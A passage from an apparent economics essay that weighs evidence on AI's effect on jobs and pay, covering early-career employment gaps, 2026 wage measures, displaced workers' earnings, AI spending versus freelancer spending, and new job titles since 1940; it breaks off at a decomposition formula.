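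Early-career employment in highly exposed occupations declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This held even where employers also provided their own chatbots and training. The findings come from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 about their use of chatbots and their employers' policies. The survey covered eleven occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support, and the study linked the answers to official records of everyone who worked at those workplaces.

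The Danish study measures adoption better, because many firms use chatbots without ever advertising for an AI specialist. A firm that does advertise for one may also be reorganizing in other ways that reduce its need for juniors. But the Danish records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much of the work they can do now. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their estimates would be too close to zero if firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI. In Lambert and Schindler's model, firms have good reason to do that, since training a beginner pays off only years later. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, partly because exposed occupations kept a stable share of all hours worked in Denmark. But that is weaker evidence about beginners, because they work only a small part of those hours.

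### What happens to people looking for work

*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, uses the US government's monthly household survey. It groups people by the AI exposure of their occupation and by how often job advertisements in their industry ask for AI skills. Between the end of 2022 and May 2026, the unemployment rate rose by slightly less than one percentage point for people above average on both measures and by 0.4 points for people below average on both. Most of the difference comes from unemployed people taking longer to find work. The rate at which people lost jobs changed by similar amounts in all groups.

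These results cover all ages, so they complement the payroll data. A 45-year-old analyst who keeps her job looks unaffected in the ADP figures, even if she would now struggle to find another. Ahn and Carollo also see signs that job-finding in the most exposed group recovered in the first half of 2026. If the recovery continues, it would suggest that firms paused hiring while they worked out what AI could do, as the paper proposes, and did not permanently stop needing people.

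Unemployed people who have never worked can't be grouped by previous occupation. People with no recorded previous occupation, nearly all of them new entrants, account for about 0.2 points of the 0.7-point rise in US unemployment between November 2022 and May 2026. Ahn and Carollo can only estimate this group's exposure to AI from people with similar education and other characteristics.

Fairlie and Wu avoid this problem by looking at recent graduates as a group, defined as people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is usually almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compare summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates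 who say they want a job but aren't actively looking raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence against a gradual decline that began in 2023, because the comparison years would include much of that decline. A graduate who trained as a programmer and works in a café counts as employed, and one who stays at university to avoid a bad job market drops out of the sample.

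### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and remote work

US interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates make it less attractive to pay now for training that produces a skilled worker later. To test this explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use estimates of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Rate-sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, mostly have low AI exposure. Adjusting for rate sensitivity barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly capture industries that produce goods, so they might miss an unusual effect on software firms. The timing is more persuasive evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because the gap continued to widen after rates had stabilized and then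 fallen.

The correction of pandemic over-hiring explains more of the early decline. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell back to its earlier relative level by November 2022. A simple correction should have stopped there, but the decline continued for about another 17 points. Leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference, and leaving out technology firms makes only a small one, so the cause isn't just that technology companies hired too many programmers.

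AI probably doesn't explain all of the decline since November 2022. With the fullest set of controls, the gap becomes significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* attributes the earlier decline mainly to other factors.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler analyzed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with, and the rank correlation between AI exposure and suitability for remote work across occupations is 0.77. Taken separately, a score two standard deviations higher on either measure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both measures, the effect of remote work remained,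 while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring. Beginners learn by asking questions and watching colleagues, and managers find it harder to judge someone new from a distance. Lambert and Schindler cite a study in which software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their work. The timing also fits. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

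But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP data, they got the opposite result. With both measures included, one standard deviation more AI exposure predicted a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, and remote work predicted no fall. The ADP analysis uses payroll records and defines juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler use résumés posted online and define juniors by position and work history. Because AI exposure and remote work are so closely related, modest differences in the data can change which one appears to predict the fall. The two causes may not be separate, either. Work that a manager can assign and check entirely online is easier to give to a machine, and firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later.

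Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the Canaries result more than controlling for any other factor, halving the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 points. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or if demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the smaller number is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is particularly good at what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, so changes affecting only graduates can't fully explain it.

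Interest rates and pandemic hiring therefore seem unlikely to explain why the gap kept growing through 2025 and 2026. AI probably contributed, because the losses are largest where people use AI to replace work, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. How much AI contributed is unclear, and remote work and changes in graduate education could account for half of the gap or more.

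### Why the studies can all be right

Suppose AI leads all employers in exposed fields, including those that have not yet adopted it, to hire 10% fewer beginners. The table shows the results that four of the studies' methods would give, depending on what happens to the people who would have been hired.

| Method | If they find other work | If they find no work |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in more and less exposed occupations (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | A gap opens | A gap opens |
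| Workplaces with and without chatbot policies (Humlum and Vestergaard) | No difference | No difference |
| Junior share of new hires (Lambert and Schindler) | Falls in exposed occupations | Falls in exposed occupations |
| Unemployment among recent graduates (Fairlie and Wu) | Little change | Rises |

The same labor market can thus have a falling junior share, a gap between occupations, no difference between adopters and others, and stable graduate unemployment. The table also shows that most of the debate is about whether AI has closed some entry routes. Only graduate unemployment, the least disputed of these measures, gives direct evidence on whether other routes remain open.

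### When weak entry-level hiring would indicate general substitution

Ordinary automation also closes off entry-level jobs, as it did for young telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s. A 19% gap in exposed occupations is therefore about as likely under ordinary automation as in the early stages of general substitution. The gap would be stronger evidence of general substitution if beginners could not find comparable work anywhere, or if it spread to older workers faster than aging alone would explain.

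So far, many young people seem to be working elsewhere. Exposed occupations held about 57% of early-career jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, so an 11% fall in those jobs removed about 6% of all early-career jobs. Growth in less exposed occupations replaced about two-thirds of that loss, so total employment at these ages fell by 1.9%. Employment grew in every older age group. But in less exposed occupations, young workers' employment did not grow noticeably faster than older workers', as it might have if many young workers had been diverted there. They may have gone to firms outside the sample, which underrepresents shops, restaurants and hotels.

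National data suggest that some young workers found similar work in other industries. In the American Community Survey, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by 8% in professional services, information and finance between 2022 and 2024, but rose by about 13% in education, health care and public administration. The Census Bureau changed its weighting of the survey in 2024, but unweighted counts of respondents show the same pattern. A graduate who would have kept the books at a consulting firm may now do so at a hospital. General substitution would eventually eliminate that option too, since an AI that can do a consulting firm's accounts can presumably do a hospital's.

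None of these figures shows whether the new jobs are as good as the ones they replace. Researchers could get a better measure by tracking everyone who finishes a given course of study, including those who don't find work. For each field, they could find the inflation-adjusted pay that three-quarters of 2015 to 2017 graduates had reached after two years, then calculate what share of each later class reaches the same level. If AI eliminated the jobs computer science graduates usually take but they found equally good jobs in other fields, the share would stay near 75%. A fall to 50% in one field would suggest ordinary automation with a painful adjustment, but a similar fall in every field would be much harder to explain as ordinary automation.

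The same calculation for people who complete apprenticeships or leave school for physical work would help to distinguish general substitution from substitution only in cognitive work. If new electricians and care workers did as well as earlier ones while graduates in every field did worse, the problem would be confined to cognitive work. Researchers would need to separately count people who go on to further study, because a bad job market encourages people to stay in education. As with displaced workers, the fair comparison is with earlier entrants who faced similar unemployment.

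The table below gives a baseline for judging whether the gap is moving to older workers. It shows how much employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations changed relative to the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. The figures are in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the standard errors in the Canaries study.

| Age | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
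|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (± 7.1) | −19.3 (± 6.5) |
| 26–30 | −4.8 (± 6.5) | −7.4 (± 5.5) |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (± 5.9) | −3.0 (± 5.5) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 (± 6.1) | −3.2 (± 5.1) |
| 41–49 | +3.1 (± 6.3) | +1.7 (± 4.7) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (± 5.7) | −1.7 (± 4.5) |

Some of the employment gap would move into older age groups simply because the affected workers age. Someone who was 25 and failed to get a job in an exposed occupation in November 2022 was 28 or 29 by June 2026. A firm that didn't hire her at 25 would have one fewer employee in her late twenties, even if it valued experienced staff as much as ever. If firms had changed only their hiring of people under 26, the oldest affected workers would not reach 34 until about 2032. The modest gap among 26-to-30-year-olds is therefore not evidence that AI has begun to replace experienced workers.

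A faster spread to older workers would be more informative. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports a weaker version of the early-career pattern up to age 34, which is older than this mechanism can explain by 2026. But the margins of error for the 31-to-34 group in the table easily include zero. A gap of 10 points among workers in their late thirties by 2028 would suggest that experience no longer protected them, because they were already established when ChatGPT appeared.

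Researchers can separate the two explanations by tracking people by birth year and counting hires and departures separately at each age. If the shortfall shrinks as a group gets older, its members entered the occupation late. If experienced people start losing exposed jobs at a higher rate, or can't find new ones after losing them, the problem is no longer confined to entry. Ahn and Carollo found that people with high AI exposure in high-adoption industries make up a growing share of permanent job losers aged 25 to 64, especially among graduates. However, these workers' overall rate of job loss has not risen much more than other people's.

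Even if the gap reached every age group, it would be equally consistent with cognitive-only and general substitution as long as it stayed within office work, so the hiring of beginners in the least exposed occupations matters more than the size of the gap. One figure in the dashboard's October 2026 update is mildly worrying. Over the previous year, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth of occupations, after growing by an average of 1.3% a year since November 2022. It fell by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth, so the difference was only 1.8 points, and anyone tracking that difference alone might have thought the situation was improving.

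Other evidence makes AI an unlikely cause. Employment of young men in the least exposed occupations grew by 1.1% over the same year, and among home health aides, early-career workers have gained more than any other age group. The least exposed fifth also accounts for only about 6% of jobs in the sample, so a few large employers could change the figure. The case for general substitution would be much stronger if employment of both young men and young women in these occupations fell for several years while the economy grew, and if fewer trainees started as electricians, cooks and care workers even though customers were buying more of their services.

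## Reading wages

If employers needed fewer people for almost everything, pay would eventually fall as well as hiring. But a fall in average real (inflation-adjusted) pay is weak evidence of general substitution, because inflation alone can cause it. According to Trading Economics, which republishes official data, the largest yearly fall in real average hourly earnings on record was 3.4% in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Prices also rose faster than pay in 2026. Reuters' *Slower wage growth curbs US labor costs in third quarter* (2026) attributes this mostly to the AI investment boom and the war with Iran, which made energy and fertilizer more expensive. AI can therefore lower real wages by raising prices, even if it replaces no workers.

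Weak hiring also holds pay down, whatever its cause. Many workers get their biggest raises by changing employer, and EPI's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026) points out that they can't do this when few firms are hiring, even if unemployment is low.

Economists' models also differ on the direction of wages. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise for years and then collapse, while in Restrepo's model, workers end up no worse off than before AGI. In one case in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wages of workers whom AI can replace fall during the transition and later start rising again. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers wages only if it substitutes for labor more easily than any existing estimate suggests.

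### Why the late-2026 figures disagree

In November 2026, average hourly earnings were 3.0% higher than a year earlier. Rainey compares this with inflation of 3.7%, which implies that real earnings fell by about 0.7%. Yet *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), shows real hourly compensation rising by 0.7% over the year to the third quarter. BLS's *Employment Cost Index* (2026) shows real private-sector wages falling by 0.6% over the year to September.

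| Measure | Period | Yearly change | After inflation | Includes benefits? | Affected by changes in the mix of jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly earnings | November 2026 | +3.0% | About −0.7% | No | Yes |
| Employment Cost Index, private wages | September 2026 | +3.1% | −0.6% | No | No |
| Employment Cost Index, private wages and benefits | September 2026 | +3.4% | About −0.3% | Yes | No |
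| Hourly compensation, nonfarm business | Third quarter of 2026 | +4.2% | +0.7% | Yes | Yes |

The first and last rows differ by 1.4 percentage points after inflation. Only about 0.2 points of this comes from the difference in inflation figures, since the compensation series implies inflation of about 3.5% over the four quarters. Benefits probably account for about another 0.3 points, judging by the difference between the two Employment Cost Index rows. Benefit costs rose by 3.9%, and an economist quoted by Reuters says health insurance costs are growing at their fastest rate since 2005. When an employer pays more for the same insurance, labor costs rise but the employee has no more money to spend.

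The remaining 0.9 points come from differences in dates, coverage and the mix of jobs. Average hourly earnings cover private payroll jobs outside farming, while the compensation series also covers business owners and unpaid family workers.

The dates don't match well even within the first row. A government shutdown prevented BLS from collecting prices in October 2025, so there is no yearly inflation figure for October 2026. The 3.7% is for September, as BLS's *Real Earnings* (2026) shows. The same release shows that real hourly earnings fell by 0.5% over the year to September, but real weekly earnings were flat because people worked slightly longer hours.

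The choice of price index affects measured real pay, often by more than it did in 2026. The Hamilton Project's *Has pay kept up with inflation?* (2024) compares the Consumer Price Index (CPI), which is closer to what households pay out of pocket, with the Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCE) index, which includes more costs that others pay on households' behalf. Real pay had grown faster since 2019 when adjusted with the PCE index than with the CPI. But in September 2026 the CPI was up 3.7% and the PCE index 3.6%, so switching between them would change little.

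Quarterly compensation figures are also volatile. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported in August that real hourly compensation had fallen at an annualized rate of 3.1% in the second quarter. BLS has since lowered its estimate of compensation growth for that quarter by a percentage point, and it now shows real hourly compensation rising at an annualized rate of 1.0% in the third. Real pay in late 2026 was probably flat or falling slightly, and none of the official measures shows a collapse.

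### How missing juniors raise average pay

Average pay can rise even if nobody gets a raise. In April 2020, real average hourly earnings were up by a record 7.7% because employers had let lower-paid workers go, as Calculated Risk (2025) notes.

A slump in entry-level hiring has the same effect more slowly. Suppose a firm has 80 experienced employees earning $50 an hour and 20 juniors earning $25, for an average of $45. If the firm stops replacing juniors who leave and their number falls to 10, the average rises by 4.9%, to $47.22. Even if all the remaining employees then took a 3% pay cut, the average would be 1.8% higher than at the start.

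This complicates the pay figures for the industries most exposed to AI. Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reports in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* that average weekly pay in computer systems design has risen by 16.7% since fall 2022, against 7.5% nationally, while employment in the industry has fallen by 5%. If all the lost jobs had belonged to juniors on half the average wage, losing them would have raised average pay by about 2.6%. That would leave most of the gap with national pay growth unexplained, though the average would have risen further if firms also added senior staff.

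The effect on average pay across the whole economy is small, because early-career workers hold less than a tenth of jobs in the ADP payroll data. If their share fell from 8% to 7.4% and they earned half as much as everyone else, average pay would rise by 0.3%.

The Employment Cost Index avoids the problem by keeping the mix of occupations and industries fixed. Another solution is to follow the same people over time. In the Atlanta Fed's *3-Month Moving Average of Unweighted Median Weekly Wage Growth* (2026), the median worker earned 3.9% more in May 2026 than a year before. But everyone in that comparison has gained a year of experience, which usually raises pay, and it leaves out people who lost their jobs and didn't find new ones.

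Three narrower measures would be more informative than any of these averages: pay in the occupations least exposed to AI, what displaced workers earn in their next jobs, and how pay changes with the cost of AI.

### Pay in the least exposed occupations

Office workers who lose their jobs to AI will look for work in kitchens, care homes and building sites, and the extra competition should hold down pay there. Suppose an economy has 40 million office workers and 60 million in-person workers, and a tenth of the office workers switch to in-person work. The in-person workforce grows by 6.7%. If each 1% increase in workers lowers pay by 0.5%, in-person pay ends up 3.3% lower than it would have been. Over five years, that is less than 0.7 percentage points a year, which inflation or a labor shortage could easily hide. If cheaper office work also leaves customers with more money for restaurants and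 home repairs, pay might not fall at all.

It therefore helps to look at pay and employment together:

| Real pay in low-exposure occupations | Employment there | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Customers are buying more in-person services |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Workers are scarce, for example because of low immigration |
| Falls | Rises | Displaced office workers are crowding in |
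| Falls | Falls, although customers are buying more | Machines are replacing in-person workers too |

Ordinary automation and the early years of cognitive-only substitution could both produce the pattern in the first row. Crowding in would suggest that cognitive-only substitution was well advanced, though general substitution might pass through the same stage if machines took over office work first. The pattern in the last row would be strong evidence for general substitution if it lasted several years. Researchers could run the test with payroll counts and Employment Cost Index data for individual occupations, sorted by AI exposure.

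There was little sign of crowding in by late 2026. Baker (2026), in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, calculates that pay for restaurant workers below supervisor level rose by 4.4% over the year, compared with an average of 3.0% for all private employees. Between the previous three months and September to November, it rose at an annual rate of 5.5%. He warns that these figures are erratic and that BLS often revises them heavily. Restaurants and hotels were also losing jobs in November, and net immigration was near zero, so a shortage of workers is a plausible explanation for the pay growth and could hide a modest amount of crowding in.

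Bank records show the same pattern. Tinsley and Bowley (2026), in *The Institute Employment Report*, found that after-tax pay in lower-income households was 4.7% higher in August 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 3.5% in higher-income households. But low income is a poor proxy for low exposure. Cashiers and office clerks were among the most common highly exposed occupations in a study of job training that Harvard Gazette (2025) described.

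Crowding by displaced workers also affects comparisons between exposed and unexposed occupations. Davis found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022 across 205 occupations. That result could mean that AI has had no effect on pay, or that crowding has lowered pay in unexposed occupations by as much as AI has lowered it in exposed ones. The second explanation looks unlikely so far, because average wage growth in these occupations was 2.2 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend, though inflation may account for much of that.

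Although the overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth is flat, Davis finds that it varies with an occupation's experience premium, which is how much more experienced workers earn than new ones. The median premium is 40%, but it is below 10% for ticket agents and above 100% for lawyers. He estimates that in an occupation with no premium, one standard deviation more AI exposure is associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. In occupations with premiums in the highest tenth, the same increase in exposure is associated with growth about 0.2 points higher.

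That pattern fits ordinary automation, in which AI takes over what people learn from textbooks and makes practical experience more valuable. Under general substitution, AI would replace experience too, so the experience premium in exposed occupations would eventually shrink. AI's benefits for exposed workers may already be starting to decline. Ahn and Carollo found that wages used to grow faster for workers with high AI exposure than for others, and that this advantage narrowed markedly after language models were introduced.

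Quarterly figures from the Employment Cost Index imply that compensation rose by about 2.7% over the year to September 2026 in private-sector sales and office jobs, but by about 3.6% in management and professional jobs. The gap may reflect automation, since clerical work is easier to automate than management, but it could also reflect the volatility of sales pay.

### What displaced workers earn next

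A displaced worker's next wage depends on what other employers will pay for the work that person can still do. That wage can fall sharply even under ordinary automation, so the test needs a historical baseline.

*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels. They used surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. They identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980, and compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with people who lost other jobs. The first group took about a month longer to find work, and their real earnings fell by over 3% more when they did. Many moved into more routine jobs because the technology that had eliminated their old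 jobs had also made their skills less valuable.

Over ten years, real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less for people displaced by technology than for people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than for other displaced workers. Suppose three people each earn $60,000 and real earnings normally grow by 20% over a decade. After ten years, the one who was never displaced would earn $72,000, the one displaced for another reason $69,000, and the one displaced by technology about $66,000. These losses happened while the economy was creating plenty of new work for people.

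General substitution might not widen the pay gap between the last two people, because it would lower the pay offered to all job seekers, whatever had happened to their previous jobs. Both might end up on $45,000. As with re-employment rates, researchers therefore need to compare displaced workers with those displaced in earlier periods.

Wage comparisons for displaced workers should count people who find no work as earning nothing. Suppose ten people who each earned $60,000 lose their jobs, and a year later eight of them have found work at $54,000. Those with jobs earn 90% of their old pay, and the group as a whole earns 72%. If hiring then gets worse and only five out of ten find work, but at $57,000, the average for those with jobs rises to 95% while the group's total falls to 47.5%. Researchers could calculate this from the quarterly wage records that the Census Bureau uses to follow workers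 between employers, though a gap in the records can also mean that someone became self-employed or left the covered workforce.

AI may displace different kinds of workers than earlier technologies did. In the Goldman Sachs study, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other people displaced by technology. Brookings cites research finding that workers aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs in the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterwards than those aged 35 to 44. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) identifies 6.1 million US workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. If AI displaced mainly this group, average losses could exceed the baseline without any general fall in demand for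 labor. A fair comparison would match people by age, education and savings.

The returns to retraining are another test. In the Goldman Sachs study, people who took vocational or technical courses within three years of losing a job saw their wages grow about 2 percentage points more over the next decade. The study in Harvard Gazette found that earnings rose after training for people from high- and low-exposure occupations alike. Under general substitution, AI would soon be able to do the work people had retrained for, so these gains should shrink for every kind of course. If they shrank only for office courses, cognitive-only substitution would be a better explanation.

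### Pay and the cost of AI

In Restrepo's model, the cost of computing sets a ceiling on wages. Researchers could test this by tracking the cost of having AI do an hour's worth of an occupation's work to an acceptable standard, including the time people spend checking it, and seeing whether the occupation's pay follows that cost.

Suppose AI could do all of an accountant's tasks for $40 an hour in one year and $20 the next. If accountants' pay fell from $38 to about $20, AI's cost would be limiting their pay. If it stayed at $38, employers would still be paying for something besides those tasks that AI couldn't supply, or would be adjusting slowly. A fall in one occupation could also occur under ordinary automation. If pay tracked the cost of AI in most occupations, including physical ones, that would be close to direct evidence of general substitution. No official series measures AI's cost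 per hour of equivalent human work.

The nearest evidence comes from the spending records of firms that pay their bills through Ramp, a provider of business cards and payment software. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) studies firms that were hiring freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It groups them by the share of their spending that went to these marketplaces, on the theory that the heaviest users had the most to gain from AI. It then compares how each group's spending on freelancers and on AI (measured as payments to OpenAI and Anthropic) changed up to the third quarter of 2025.

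The most exposed firms had directed at least three-quarters of their spending to the marketplaces. Compared with the least exposed firms, their freelance spending fell by 15 percentage points as a share of the total, while their AI spending rose by 0.8 points. Stevens reports that each $1 drop in freelance spending at these firms came with about $0.03 of additional AI spending, but dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, so the figure is uncertain. In the next most exposed group, each $1 drop came with $0.30 of additional AI spending.

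The comparison may overstate how cheaply AI replaced freelancers. The most exposed firms were spending unusually heavily on freelancers in late 2021, and firms selected for unusually high spending tend to cut back later anyway. If half the decline in freelance spending had nothing to do with AI, replacing $1 of labor would cost $0.06, not $0.03. The records also omit what firms spent on AI from Google and Microsoft, on computing infrastructure and on extra engineers. Some firms may have given the freelancers' work to their own employees.

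Even an accurate ratio for these firms would not cap wages across the economy. If it did, nobody would pay a $40-an-hour worker more than about $1.20 an hour. Firms first hand over the tasks that AI does most cheaply, while a wage ceiling depends on the most valuable work a person can still do. An illustrator who can no longer sell simple logos may still earn a good living by working out what a difficult client wants. Prices would also change if every employer tried the same switch, because demand for computing would jump and displaced freelancers would lower their rates.

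The ratio changes a lot when it is calculated from totals in the same data. Across the firms Stevens studied, online marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI's share rose from nothing to 2.85%. By that crude measure, firms added more than $5 of AI spending for each $1 they cut from freelancing, so most of the AI spending must have had purposes other than replacing freelancers. Stevens says his results don't show what happens to total demand for labor, which could rise if firms need enough people to deploy and maintain AI.

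Researchers could run a better test by repeatedly asking freelancers and AI services to quote for the same set of tasks, and having clients judge the results without knowing who produced them. Freelance rates are a good place to start because freelancers agree a new price for each project, whereas most employees' pay changes slowly.

### Why hiring moves before pay

Employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff, partly because pay cuts damage morale and may drive away the best workers. Leaving a vacancy unfilled is easier. This wage stickiness helps explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found large changes in early-career employment but little change in base pay.

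A firm can still reduce real pay by giving raises below inflation, but this takes time. Suppose AI makes an employee's work 20% less valuable and her employer responds by freezing her pay. At 3.7% inflation, her real pay takes about six years to fall by 20%. At 2% inflation, it takes about eleven. If she instead gets 3% annual raises while inflation is 3.7%, the same drop takes more than thirty years.

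If many employers wanted to cut pay but felt unable to, the share of workers whose hourly pay is the same as a year earlier might rise. In the Atlanta Fed's *3-Month Moving Average of Unweighted Unchanged Hourly Wage Growth* (2026), that share fell slightly, from 13.4% in September 2025 to about 13.1% in January 2026. These figures cover all occupations, so they could miss widespread pay freezes in a few occupations exposed to AI.

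Pay for new hires can change sooner, since an employer can lower a starting salary without cutting anyone's wage. But average pay still responds slowly. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year and their replacements start on 20% less than the people they replace, the firm's average pay falls by only 2% in the first year. Average pay doesn't fall even that much at a firm that has stopped hiring, so the slump in entry-level hiring also delays the evidence from pay.

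The pay of people who change jobs gives some indication of what employers will offer. In ADP data reported by Fortune (2026), pay in January 2026 was 6.4% higher than a year earlier for people who had changed employer and 4.5% higher for those who had stayed. The gap was the smallest since November 2020, which suggests weaker competition for workers, but any hiring slowdown would narrow it. Ahn and Carollo found that wage growth among job changers was higher for those with high AI exposure but lower for those in industries that had adopted more AI.

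Pay could therefore plausibly lag hiring by several years under both ordinary automation and general substitution. Stable pay up to late 2026 is only weak evidence against general substitution (a likelihood ratio slightly below 1), especially for experienced employees. Starting pay for the same job and level of experience should respond much earlier. A real decline in starting pay for office jobs would fit ordinary automation or cognitive-only substitution. If starting pay also fell for cooks, electricians and care workers while their employers served more customers with fewer staff, general substitution would become much more likely.

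## Measuring whether new tasks for people keep appearing

Hiring and pay mostly reflect demand for work that people already do. Over decades, demand for labor has also depended on new kinds of work, such as designing websites or servicing wind turbines. Under general substitution, AI would do this new work too, so evidence that people were losing new tasks almost as soon as the tasks appeared would strongly favor that explanation over ordinary automation. Official statistics are poorly suited to finding such evidence because they are slow to recognize new jobs and don't record new tasks that machines do from the start.

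### New job titles since 1940

The best long-run evidence comes from the Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and coders use the index to assign each answer to an occupation. When coders keep seeing a title that doesn't fit, managers review it and may add it to the index. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions to find titles added between 1940 and 2018. They left out titles that only reworded old ones, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already there. The additions they counted include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970 and wind turbine technician in 2010.

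"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. The Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title, so these figures are calculated as if workers were spread evenly across the titles in their occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method counts 5% of its workers as doing new work.

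That assumption probably makes the estimates too high. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used what individual workers wrote on survey forms between 2011 and 2023 and found that 18.3% were in jobs introduced since 1970. The older method gives about a third. Their figure is conservative because they required a closer match before counting a job as new. The error in the 60% estimate may be smaller, because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to gain workers.

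Even on the lower figures, new work has been important for a long time. In 1950, 7.2% of workers had jobs introduced since 1930. That is about 3.6 percentage points per decade, almost the same as the average for the five decades after 1970.

The figures for single decades are much less reliable. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports, from the data behind *New Frontiers*, that titles added in the previous ten years accounted for 3.8% of labor in 1990 and 11.4% in 2000. It also cites an earlier study by the economist Jeffrey Lin, where the share fell from 8.2% to 4.4% over the same period. The Census Bureau made few updates to its index in 1990, apparently for administrative reasons, which may explain part of the disagreement. A halving of new titles in one decade could therefore reflect a change in how the Bureau updates its index.

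The index is also too slow to show what AI is doing. It didn't include "Artificial intelligence specialist" until 2000, and the latest edition that researchers have used dates from 2018, before ChatGPT. The index can't show how long new jobs last either, because the Bureau doesn't systematically remove obsolete titles.

### Which inventions create work for people

Autor and colleagues used patents to test where new job titles come from. They compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. Job titles in the census index show what an occupation produces, so a patent with similar wording counts as augmenting, meaning that it could improve or extend that product. Labor Department descriptions of duties show what the workers do, so a patent with wording similar to those duties counts as automating. The researchers measured similarity with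 software that represents words as points, with related words close together, and kept the most similar 15% of patent-occupation pairs. For example, a 1999 patent on strengthening and repairing fingernails counts as augmenting for the occupation that includes nail technicians, and a 1976 patent on an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automating for mail handlers.

An occupation with 10% more augmenting patents gained new titles about 1.8% faster over a decade. Automating patents did not predict new titles once Autor and colleagues accounted for augmenting ones. Employment grew in occupations more exposed to augmentation and shrank in those more exposed to automation. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used only the variation in patents that came from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that the results arose because growing occupations attracted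 more inventors. But the two kinds of patent often affect the same occupations (the correlation since 1980 is 0.74), so the method separates them imperfectly.

It is doubtful that augmentation will keep creating work for people. Autor and colleagues think automation may well create new tasks for machines, but they cannot measure those tasks. In the period they studied, a technology that made a designer's products more varied usually created more work for designers, because no machine could do the extra designing. An AI model might improve the product and also do the extra designing.

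New kinds of work also depend on demand. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it affected, and demographic changes that raised demand for an occupation's services sped it up. In their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues found that US counties where the government financed large factories during the Second World War had a 0.35 percentage point higher share of workers in new kinds of jobs by 1950, though there had been no such difference in 1940. A shortage of new kinds of jobs during a recession would therefore be weak evidence about AI.

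### Displacement and reinstatement rates

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the balance between lost and new tasks from industry accounts instead of job titles. Total pay equals output multiplied by the labor share, which lets them divide its growth into four parts:

Growth in total pay = productivity effect + composition effect + substitution effect + change in task content

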